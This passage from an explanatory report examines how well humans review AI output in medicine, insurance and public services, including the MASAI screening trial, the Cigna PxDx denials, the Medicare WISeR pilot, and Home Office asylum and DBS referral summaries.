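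Physicians also consult language models while making a diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because it included only trained physicians, but it does show that training did not remove the problem.

People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases. Those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its score is dated, but the result is still informative because the physicians had access to a better source of diagnoses and gained almost nothing from it. They may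 have ignored good advice or prompted the model poorly.

Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make some of them less accurate. They have to decide case by case whether to accept the model's advice, often without any outward sign of whether it is right. If the model is right much more often than the reviewer, a reviewer who overrules it freely will introduce more errors than they remove.

Sánchez concludes that hospitals cannot infer a benefit from a model's accuracy and should measure how clinicians perform with and without the model. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, developed a procedure for measuring how AI affects the people who use it. TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes their experiment, in which more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used three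 AI tools to assess ten historical patient cases. The number of students is large enough to measure their responses quite precisely, but 12 nurses are too few to show whether experience changes those responses, and ten cases can cover only a few of the ways an AI might mislead someone.

### Working against the clock

None of the results so far isolates the effect of time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested that effect with 28 pathology experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same experiment in more depth, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

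The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this routinely because some genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour. If they overestimate the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged them again with an estimate from a real AI model. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

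On average, the AI made participants' estimates more accurate. Without a countdown, estimates were off by 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it. With a countdown, they were off by 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 without it. Participants who had both the AI and a countdown were therefore slightly more accurate than those who had neither.

The average error shrank with AI, but the results look less favourable around the 25 per cent threshold, the minimum share of tumour cells for one common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold from the side they had chosen when working alone. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

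Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. This rate is not comparable with the 36 per cent from Milan, which counted only cases in which the AI was wrong. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a fifth of the pathology estimates, the same 38 changes would be 34 per cent of those cases. Some participants would probably also have changed their estimates after two weeks without any AI, since tumour estimates vary a lot even among experts. The experiment had no group that judged the images twice unaided, so it cannot separate these changes from the effect of the AI.

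Harmful changes were no more frequent with the countdown (19) than without it (19). The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but they varied so widely that, with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that people lean more on AI when they are hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far a participant's final answer had moved from their first answer towards the AI's:

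reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. If a pathologist first says 20 per cent, the AI says 40 and the pathologist settles on 30, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer completely. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant but modest increase.

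Giving the AI about half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually produces a better estimate than either. But participants still moved towards the AI's advice when it was poor, although they moved less. Under time pressure, someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will rely more on both, and whether they do better or worse will depend on how good the AI is.

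Earlier studies found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied more on automation when time was short, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. In a third experiment, by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people predicted students' performance with the help of AI, and those with less time found it harder to move away from a wrong suggestion. The results may conflict because using an aid also takes time. Accepting an answer that is already on the screen is the fastest option, but if people have to open another window or interpret a complicated display, they may save time by ignoring the aid and trusting their first impression. People who rely little on a machine are not necessarily checking carefully, because they may be skipping the evidence as well as the machine's advice.

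A countdown also differs from the pressure most reviewers face. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, pathologists usually feel hurried because samples are piling up rather than because each case has a time limit. A countdown forces people to look at every case for a few seconds, while a reviewer with a long queue can spend ten minutes on one case and approve the next without opening it. Laboratory experiments of this kind therefore cannot measure the errors that get through in unopened cases.

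### Experts and people with nothing at stake

Experience seems to reduce over-reliance on AI but not eliminate it. In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, although only two of the 28 participants were on the lowest level. The most experienced radiologists in Milan followed 30 per cent of the wrong grades they saw first, compared with about 42 per cent for the least experienced. Pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in an answer is poor evidence that they checked it independently.

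The strongest objection to the wider literature on automation bias is that its experiments often don't test experts on familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments that disagreed about whether people trust AI too much. Five of those that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short online tasks. The tasks were often unrelated to the participants' lives, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar work, such as asking medical students to label articles by topic. Three experiments with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four experiments that found little or none also used experts on tasks from their own field.

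Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier experiments may come from participants who had no reason to make an effort. The pattern across experiments is consistent with this, but the experiments also varied in difficulty. Many of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, and people tend to rely more on AI when the task is harder. Nobody had randomly assigned experts and online workers to the same tasks with the same AI.

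The radiology results also show that expertise and a realistic task do not eliminate the problem. Screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience were doing their normal kind of work when their detection of unmarked cancers fell from 71 to 39 per cent. An earlier meta-analysis of medical experiments, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found a smaller average effect, with wrong advice from clinical software raising the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. Doctors in an experiment know that carelessness will not harm a patient, so they may check more thoroughly at work. But at work they also have interruptions, long queues and months of experience with software that has nearly always been right.

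In Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation, online workers hurry because they earn more by finishing more tasks and lose little by being wrong. A benefits officer whose manager counts closed cases has a similar reason to hurry, however much she knows about benefits law, and the claimant suffers if she makes a mistake.

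## What has happened in medicine?

Researchers can learn whether faster review harms patients only by following real cases until the mistakes come to light, because a wrong answer in a laboratory experiment harms nobody. A Swedish team did this in breast cancer screening and found that radiologists could do much less reading without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. Weaker evidence on machine-drafted clinical notes suggests that clinicians who review a draft remove most of its serious errors but are least reliable at noticing what it leaves out. In health insurance, most of the evidence comes from reporters, lawsuits and government records. One insurer's doctors reportedly spent about a second on each refusal, and patients in a Medicare pilot waited weeks for a decision.

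### Breast screening with one reader or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI software could decide which mammograms need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas on the images.

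Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44 per cent fall in radiologists' screen-reading. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so the cut leaves about 1.12 per woman, which implies that roughly seven in eight mammograms had a single reader.

The researchers could not directly observe what the radiologists missed, so they counted interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. They are the closest measure screening has of errors that escaped detection, but they are an imperfect one. Some tumours grow only after the mammogram, so the radiologists could not have seen them, and some missed tumours grow too slowly to appear within two years. Random assignment should have spread both kinds evenly between the groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity,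 and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

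### Why "no worse" does not mean "12 per cent better"

Lund University announced 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI. The counts are correct, but they do not establish that AI caused the difference. The two groups differed by 11 women. If a coin toss had assigned each of the 175 interval cancers to a group, the groups would have differed by 10 or 11 on average.

Gommers and colleagues give the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a true fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent, including no change.

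The researchers designed the trial to test whether hospitals could save reading time without making screening much worse. Before seeing any results, they set a non-inferiority margin of 20 per cent. This margin is the largest worsening at which a new process still counts as no worse than the old one. The whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20, and its upper end was 1.18, so the new process passed.

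The trial passed this test narrowly. In a smaller trial, the same 12 per cent fall would have had a wider confidence interval, and the researchers might not have been able to conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse.

The researchers were prepared to accept up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, which is 20 per cent of the rate in the standard group. Their results make an increase of more than about 32 unlikely. Whether saving nearly half of the radiologists' reading time would justify an increase of 35 is a value judgement. It was important to make that judgement in advance, because anyone who has already seen the results can choose a margin to fit them.

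The higher sensitivity with AI is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.031), but it should be interpreted with care. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, which is consistent with the 29 per cent increase that Lund University reports. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

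Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the other 65 probably had counterparts in the standard group that nobody found within two years. Some of those would have been found at the next screening round, and finding such tumours earlier may spare a woman harsher treatment. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treating such tumours did harm without benefit. Both kinds count as successes in the sensitivity figure.

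The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). This is reassuring, because the opposite pattern would be more likely if the AI had helped radiologists find harmless tumours while distracting them from dangerous ones. But Gommers and colleagues report these numbers only descriptively, so the counts are weaker evidence than the main result.

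### What the radiologists still did

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and two read those with a high risk score. The software could remove only the second reading, so the hospitals saved time mainly on mammograms where a second reading was least likely to find anything.

The marks on the images gave a single reader some of the help that a colleague would have given. They could also mislead readers, as in the British eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. MASAI is consistent with that finding because the British team deliberately chose many cancers that the software had failed to mark. In MASAI, such cancers were only as common as in ordinary screening, and the marks helped radiologists find other cancers. Some women in the trial may have had a cancer overlooked because the software did not mark it, even if more women benefited.

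The researchers tested the risk scores and the marks together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A hospital that let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would be using a process that MASAI did not test.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. She said starting is fairly easy, since a region in principle only has to connect the software to its existing IT systems. Finding out afterwards whether the process still works is much harder, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear and a region that switches everyone to AI at once no longer has a comparison group.

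### Notes that a machine drafts

AI scribes record a clinician's conversation with a patient, convert it to text and use a language model to draft a clinical note, which the clinician corrects and approves. Unlike a mammogram, which a radiologist can look at again, the conversation is over when the patient leaves. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of such tools and related software.

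Review cut the share of notes produced by speech recognition that had a clinically significant error from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. This is a strong argument against filing drafts unread, although about one approved note in 13 still contained such an error.

Clinicians may be worse at catching errors in drafts from a language model than in speech-recognition notes, as doctors were with AI-written replies to patients in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. One likely reason is that speech recognition often leaves a visibly wrong word. O'Kane and colleagues describe a system that transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes, an error that an orthodontist would probably notice. Another reason may be that errors were so common in the speech-recognition notes that clinicians expected to find them.

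Omissions are hard to spot in a draft note because nothing in the text marks them. If a patient mentions that she has stopped taking a tablet and the draft leaves this out, the remaining sentences may all be true. To notice the gap, the clinician has to remember the conversation and compare it with the note, which is harder after seeing ten more patients. Software often misrecognised or dropped brief answers such as "mm-hm", even when they meant yes or no.

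O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47 per cent of the sentences in draft notes contained invented content, and that 3.45 per cent of the sentences in transcripts were omitted from the notes. Clinical assessors judged that 44 per cent of the inventions and 16.7 per cent of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Serious omissions could still outnumber serious inventions, because a conversation contains many more sentences than the note. If a conversation has 100 sentences and its note has 30, the expected numbers per note are about 0.2 serious inventions and 0.6 serious omissions, so the omissions, which are harder to spot, would be about three times as common.

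Clinicians leave out information too. In a comparison cited by O'Kane and colleagues, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, though it invented more. Another study found that nurses had not documented half of the patient problems they discussed aloud. A clinic that replaces rushed handwritten notes with reviewed AI drafts may therefore have better records, even if the drafts are far from complete.

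Patients may not all benefit equally from the improvement. Speech recognition made more errors with Black patients than with white patients, and more with non-native English speakers.

Reviewing the drafts also takes up part of the time they save. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. In a trial of two commercial scribes, only one reduced the time doctors spent on notes compared with usual practice, and only modestly. Several other studies found that doctors spent less time per note, but the notes were longer, which leaves more text to check.

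Clinicians may still have good reasons to want the software. In the largest survey, the share who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 per cent after the software was introduced, though most studies in this field had no control group. Doctors also said they could give patients more attention.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

A doctor who approves a bad note may have to deal with the consequences at the next appointment, but a doctor who reviews claims for an insurer usually never meets the patient. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported how doctors at the health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software picks out claims for treatments that Cigna does not accept for the patient's diagnosis.

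According to ProPublica, Cigna doctors used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) recounts these figures and the dispute that followed. At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all the claims, whereas five minutes on each would have taken about 25,000 hours.

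Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed on behalf of patients, alleges that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening any files. If so, automation bias is the wrong explanation, because the doctors never saw any evidence that could have contradicted the software and would have caught none of the errors that only the file could reveal.

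Cigna called the ProPublica report "misleading and inflammatory". It told Hilton that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It also said that most patients pay nothing more even when Cigna denies a claim. It described PxDx as a simple, standard process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests, and said that neither AI nor an algorithm powers it.

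The reply matters for judging the harm of a wrong denial, since an unexpected bill is usually less serious than a missed treatment, but it does not answer the allegation that no doctor examined the claims. How much a doctor's review matters depends on the rules in the software. A doctor would gain little by reading the file if the plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, but if a patient's history can justify an unusual test, the reason will be in the file. The speed of the process does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

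Appeals would not show it either. The Clarkson Law Firm complaint alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, a figure from insurance marketplace plans in general rather than from Cigna's own records. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 600 appeals, and even if all 600 succeeded, Cigna could say that 99.8 per cent of its denials had stood.

Patients may not know how an insurer reached its decision. The first plaintiff named in the complaint, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had an ultrasound because her doctor suspected a risk of ovarian cancer, and Cigna refused to pay the $198 bill. A Cigna medical officer later swore that PxDx had not handled her claim or those of two other plaintiffs, and the three could offer no evidence against this.

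In a ruling on 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd accepted that these three could not sue over PxDx denials, and he rejected some other claims as too late. He did not dismiss the allegation that Cigna had breached its duty to its members. Cigna's plans promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and the company argued that PxDx met this promise because doctors control it. Drozd disagreed with an interpretation that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

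### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people who are over 65 or have disabilities, has traditionally paid for most treatments without asking doctors to get permission first. It manually reviewed fewer than 1 per cent of claims, according to the legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

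In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six technology companies do the reviews with the help of AI.

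On paper, WISeR has a safeguard that patients say Cigna lacked: a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The software may approve requests automatically. This focuses clinicians on the decisions most likely to hurt patients, much as MASAI kept the second radiologist for the riskier mammograms.

Some evidence suggests that the clinicians do more than sign off on the software's decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved 62 per cent of requests on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review. Of every 38 requests not approved at first, 22 were approved later, which could not have happened if the clinicians had simply copied the software. But some of those 22 patients had to wait even though their requests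 met the rules from the start, and others may have been approved only after their doctor sent missing documents.

### How the contractors earn their money

Medicare pays its regular contractors the cost of their reviews. Under WISeR, as GAO explains, the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn money only when they refuse a request.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several rules meant to discourage wrong refusals. A company loses its payment if the doctor wins on appeal or gets the request approved on resubmission. It is paid only once per patient for a given service and must cover the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of companies that are slow or inaccurate.

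These cuts may be too small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, earning $100,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 requests that nobody challenges, and CMS cuts its pay by 10 per cent, it earns $108,000. If doctors get half of the wrong refusals overturned, the same cut leaves it with $99,000. Whether wrong refusals are profitable therefore depends heavily on how many doctors have time to challenge them. CMS can also withhold all payment or expel a company, which may be a stronger deterrent than the quality score.

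### Letters to four of the six contractors

CMS soon had to write to four of the companies about their performance. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes the letters, which became public in October 2026 through the EFF lawsuit.

| Contractor | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the agreed three | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
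| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, which it said did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters and questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

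Most of these complaints concern letters and portals rather than the AI. However quickly the software assessed a request, the patient had to wait until someone sent the decision. Zyter said its clinical review was unaffected, but that would be little comfort to a patient whose approval had not been sent. PYMNTS reports that Medicare refused to pay some doctors in Arizona who had obtained approval, because it required a tracking number that often arrived days later.

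The records that EFF obtained include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. They also show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software would not be fully functional or tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until it finished the work. If it did, Ohio patients who waited for a decision in those first weeks waited even though their requests were not being examined.

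The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell published results from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. The survey found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete within about two weeks. Her examples include Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. Virtix refused his spinal injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove a total of ten hours for an injection that had previously required one five-hour trip.

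Two of the companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. The pilot targets services that CMS believes doctors overuse, so a high refusal rate could mean that it is working, but it could equally mean that the companies are turning down valid requests. Independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample of the cases to estimate how many refusals were wrong.

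CMS defends the pilot by arguing that unnecessary procedures can hurt patients through pain, bleeding or infection. It says WISeR applies Medicare's existing rules, excludes emergency services and allows urgent requests, and it expects most answers within 72 hours, many of them much sooner. Hanson points out that the letters show a regulator setting deadlines and threatening to withhold pay, as it should, and do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Even so, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called weeks of waiting "unacceptable" at a Senate hearing reported by the Miami Herald. According to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, CMS postponed two further services in April to allow more time for preparation.

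The figures on delays come from the first four months, and the companies may have become faster since then. But part of the delay follows from the design. Most of these patients previously needed no permission, so even an answer within 72 hours can make them wait longer than before. Automation made it practical to add a new check, with its own queues, rather than speeding up an existing one.

*Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers pressed CMS in June to release more information. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. The pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

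### Why screening went better

These cases differ more clearly in what the reviewers looked at than in the quality of the software. The radiologists in MASAI saw the mammogram itself, while the Cigna doctors allegedly approved a list. Clinicians who check a drafted note fall in between, because they heard the conversation but have to rely on their memory of it. Software quality does not obviously explain the difference between the cases. EFF says little is known about the systems the WISeR companies use, and Cigna says PxDx is not AI.

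Missed cancers also come to light more reliably than wrongly refused insurance claims. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it, even if the patient never suspects an error, so the MASAI researchers could count most of the harmful misses in both groups. An insurer that relies on appeals learns of wrong refusals only when patients complain, so it can miss cases where the patient pays the bill or gives up on the treatment.

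An insurer that pays claims from its own funds saves money with each denial, and a WISeR contractor earns money with each refusal that stands. Insurers had this financial incentive long before they had the software, but refusing claims was expensive when each case took a doctor several minutes. Software can remove most of that cost.

The Swedish team spent 20 months enrolling women and two more years following them before it reported the final result. Six months after announcing WISeR, CMS launched it in six states, although doctors and one of its contractors had warned that there was too little time to prepare.

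The comparison is not entirely fair, because researchers ran the screening programme under trial conditions, while much of the evidence on insurance comes from critics who were looking for failures. A badly run screening programme might look just as bad to a reporter. But an insurer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning claims to software-assisted or ordinary review, then paying independent doctors to re-examine a sample from each group without knowing which kind of review each claim had received.

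## What has happened in policing and public protection?

Public agencies can go for years without learning of their mistakes, because a wrongly refused asylum seeker may leave the country and a wrongly accused suspect may plead guilty. The evidence on such mistakes is thinner than in medicine, where a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually. Britain's Home Office has published the time that AI summaries of asylum interviews save, but details of its checks on the live system emerged only through parliamentary questions and information requests. Police forces that use AI to draft reports often cannot tell how much officers corrected. In several wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and in a false gun alarm at a school near Baltimore, the software made the first mistake and people then failed to stop it, although they had or could easily have obtained the information they needed.

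### Summaries of asylum interviews

Home Office caseworkers who decide asylum claims have to read transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense them. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in a 2024 pilot, caseworkers with summaries went through transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster than a comparison group. Caseworkers logged the figures themselves, so they are approximate. A second tool, which searches official information about claimants' home countries, saved 37 minutes per case.

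During the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and they removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found that caseworkers' decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool, but the caseworkers who used it saw only summaries that had passed this check. The 23 minutes also cover only the caseworker's reading. If a specialist needed 25 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript, the pilot saved no staff time.

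The Home Office introduced the tool for all asylum caseworkers in April 2026 without that screening. A member of Parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, replied in *Asylum* that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. The remaining safeguard was therefore the caseworker's reading of the transcript, which the tool is meant to shorten.

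Specialists have since examined a small sample of the live summaries. The results became public through *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, and through information requests that Illingworth (2026) examined in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*.

| | Pilot (2024) | Live use (April to July 2026) |
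|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All, before use | 203 |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 45 (22%) |
| Failed a second check | None reported | 30 (15%) |

Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. The specialists gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30 of them. Open Rights Group puts the sample at 0.3 per cent of all summaries, assuming four months of an average caseload of about 17,500. The tool went live only on 27 April, and some cases may not have produced a summary, so the true share is probably somewhat higher but still very small.

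If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the failure rate on first check across all summaries is probably between 17 and 28 per cent. This does not show that the tool became twice as bad after the pilot, because the specialists may have applied a different standard. Illingworth found that, under the live rules, a summary fails if it is no use for getting oriented in the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score for this cannot make it fail. Some of the 45 failures may therefore be accurate but unhelpful, and some of the 139 passes may lack a fact the claim depends on.

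These figures don't measure how often decisions were wrong. A bad summary does no harm if the caseworker reads the transcript and notices the problem. Illingworth doubts that this happens reliably, because the tool can save the 23 minutes of reading the transcript only to the extent that the summary replaces it. This argument goes slightly too far, since someone who already knows the outline of a long document can read it faster without skipping anything, and caseworkers told the Home Office that the summary refreshed their memory of a case. But the pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, so a caseworker who doubted a fact had to search for it.

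The Home Office interviewed only 11 caseworkers after the pilot. They said that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but the radiology and pathology experiments suggest that people are poor judges of this. Caseworkers' complaints are not much better as evidence. The inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months, but if even 5 per cent of 50,000 summaries were seriously wrong, there would have been 2,500 to report. Caseworkers may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and gone back to the transcript without reporting them.

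Claimants are the most likely to notice that a summary leaves out, say, a second arrest. They can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that officials do not specifically tell claimants that AI played a part.

The Home Office maintains that people make every decision. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a spokesperson's statement to WIRED that the tools only help trained caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information. The department says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations. Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by Britain's information regulator, allowed the department to withhold information about how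 it evaluated its pilots. The borders inspectorate called one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied" last year, and has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses its next inspections.

The policy search tool now gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it. By August, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

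Decisions have not become faster either, despite the time savings. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 per cent. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain this, so the figures do not show that the tool slowed decisions. They do mean that a saving of 23 minutes on one step is a poor guide to how long a claimant waits.

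### Referrals about people who work with children

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the British lists of almost 110,000 people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers must refer staff who may pose a risk, and a caseworker reads the evidence and decides whether to take the case further. A new tool summarises every online referral and attaches the summary when the caseworker first opens the case. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, found the details in the record that the DBS published on the government's register of algorithms in October.

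About 16 caseworkers handle some 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. If this is most of their job, they have around two hours per case, which is plenty of time to read most files. The DBS states that caseworkers still review the evidence and make all the decisions. If there is a problem, it is more likely that they trust the automated process too much than that they have too little time.

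The DBS has not published an accuracy figure. It tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and finally on about 140 real ones. Even if the tool had made no serious errors in the real cases, the test could not rule out an error rate of about 2 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At 1,200 cases a month, that would be about 25 faulty summaries.

Unlike the asylum summaries in the pilot, these summaries cite a source for each point, so a caseworker can quickly check a surprising claim. Automated checks also test whether each statement follows from the passages the software retrieved. Illingworth points out that neither safeguard detects whether the software overlooked a page, such as one describing an earlier complaint.

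The DBS is much more likely to find out that it has wrongly accused someone than that it has wrongly closed a referral. Before it bars anyone, it sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a person wrongly accused can object. But if a caseworker closes a referral because the summary left out the worst evidence, nobody outside the office has seen the summary, and the child at risk cannot appeal. The DBS could estimate how often this happens by having someone reread a random sample of closed cases without the summaries.

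The DBS lists over-reliance on the tool as a risk. Its remedies include training, guidance, mandatory reading of the source material and quality checks. Illingworth objects that these mostly amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. The quality checks could do more, but only if the checkers start from the evidence rather than the summary.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

American police officers spend a lot of time writing reports, which prosecutors use to decide whether to charge someone. Draft One, made by the body-camera supplier Axon, writes a first draft from the officer's camera audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft before submitting it, and a senior officer may then approve it.

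Police departments initially reported large time savings. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. Such comparisons can mislead if officers use the software mainly for simple incidents. *No Man's Hand* (2024) avoided this problem by assigning officers at random and found no improvement in writing speed. Officers can still feel that a tool is faster when it isn't. After a randomised trial in one department, 48 per cent of those who had used an AI writing tool said it saved them time, even though they rated its effect on speed no higher than their colleagues without it did.

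Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. EFF reported that their deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings, but that reviewing the drafts took up some of the time saved. This may reassure defendants, because it suggests that officers were reading the drafts. A department that saves 15 minutes on a 23-minute report should want to know which part of the work disappeared, because writing a report also makes an officer go back over what happened.

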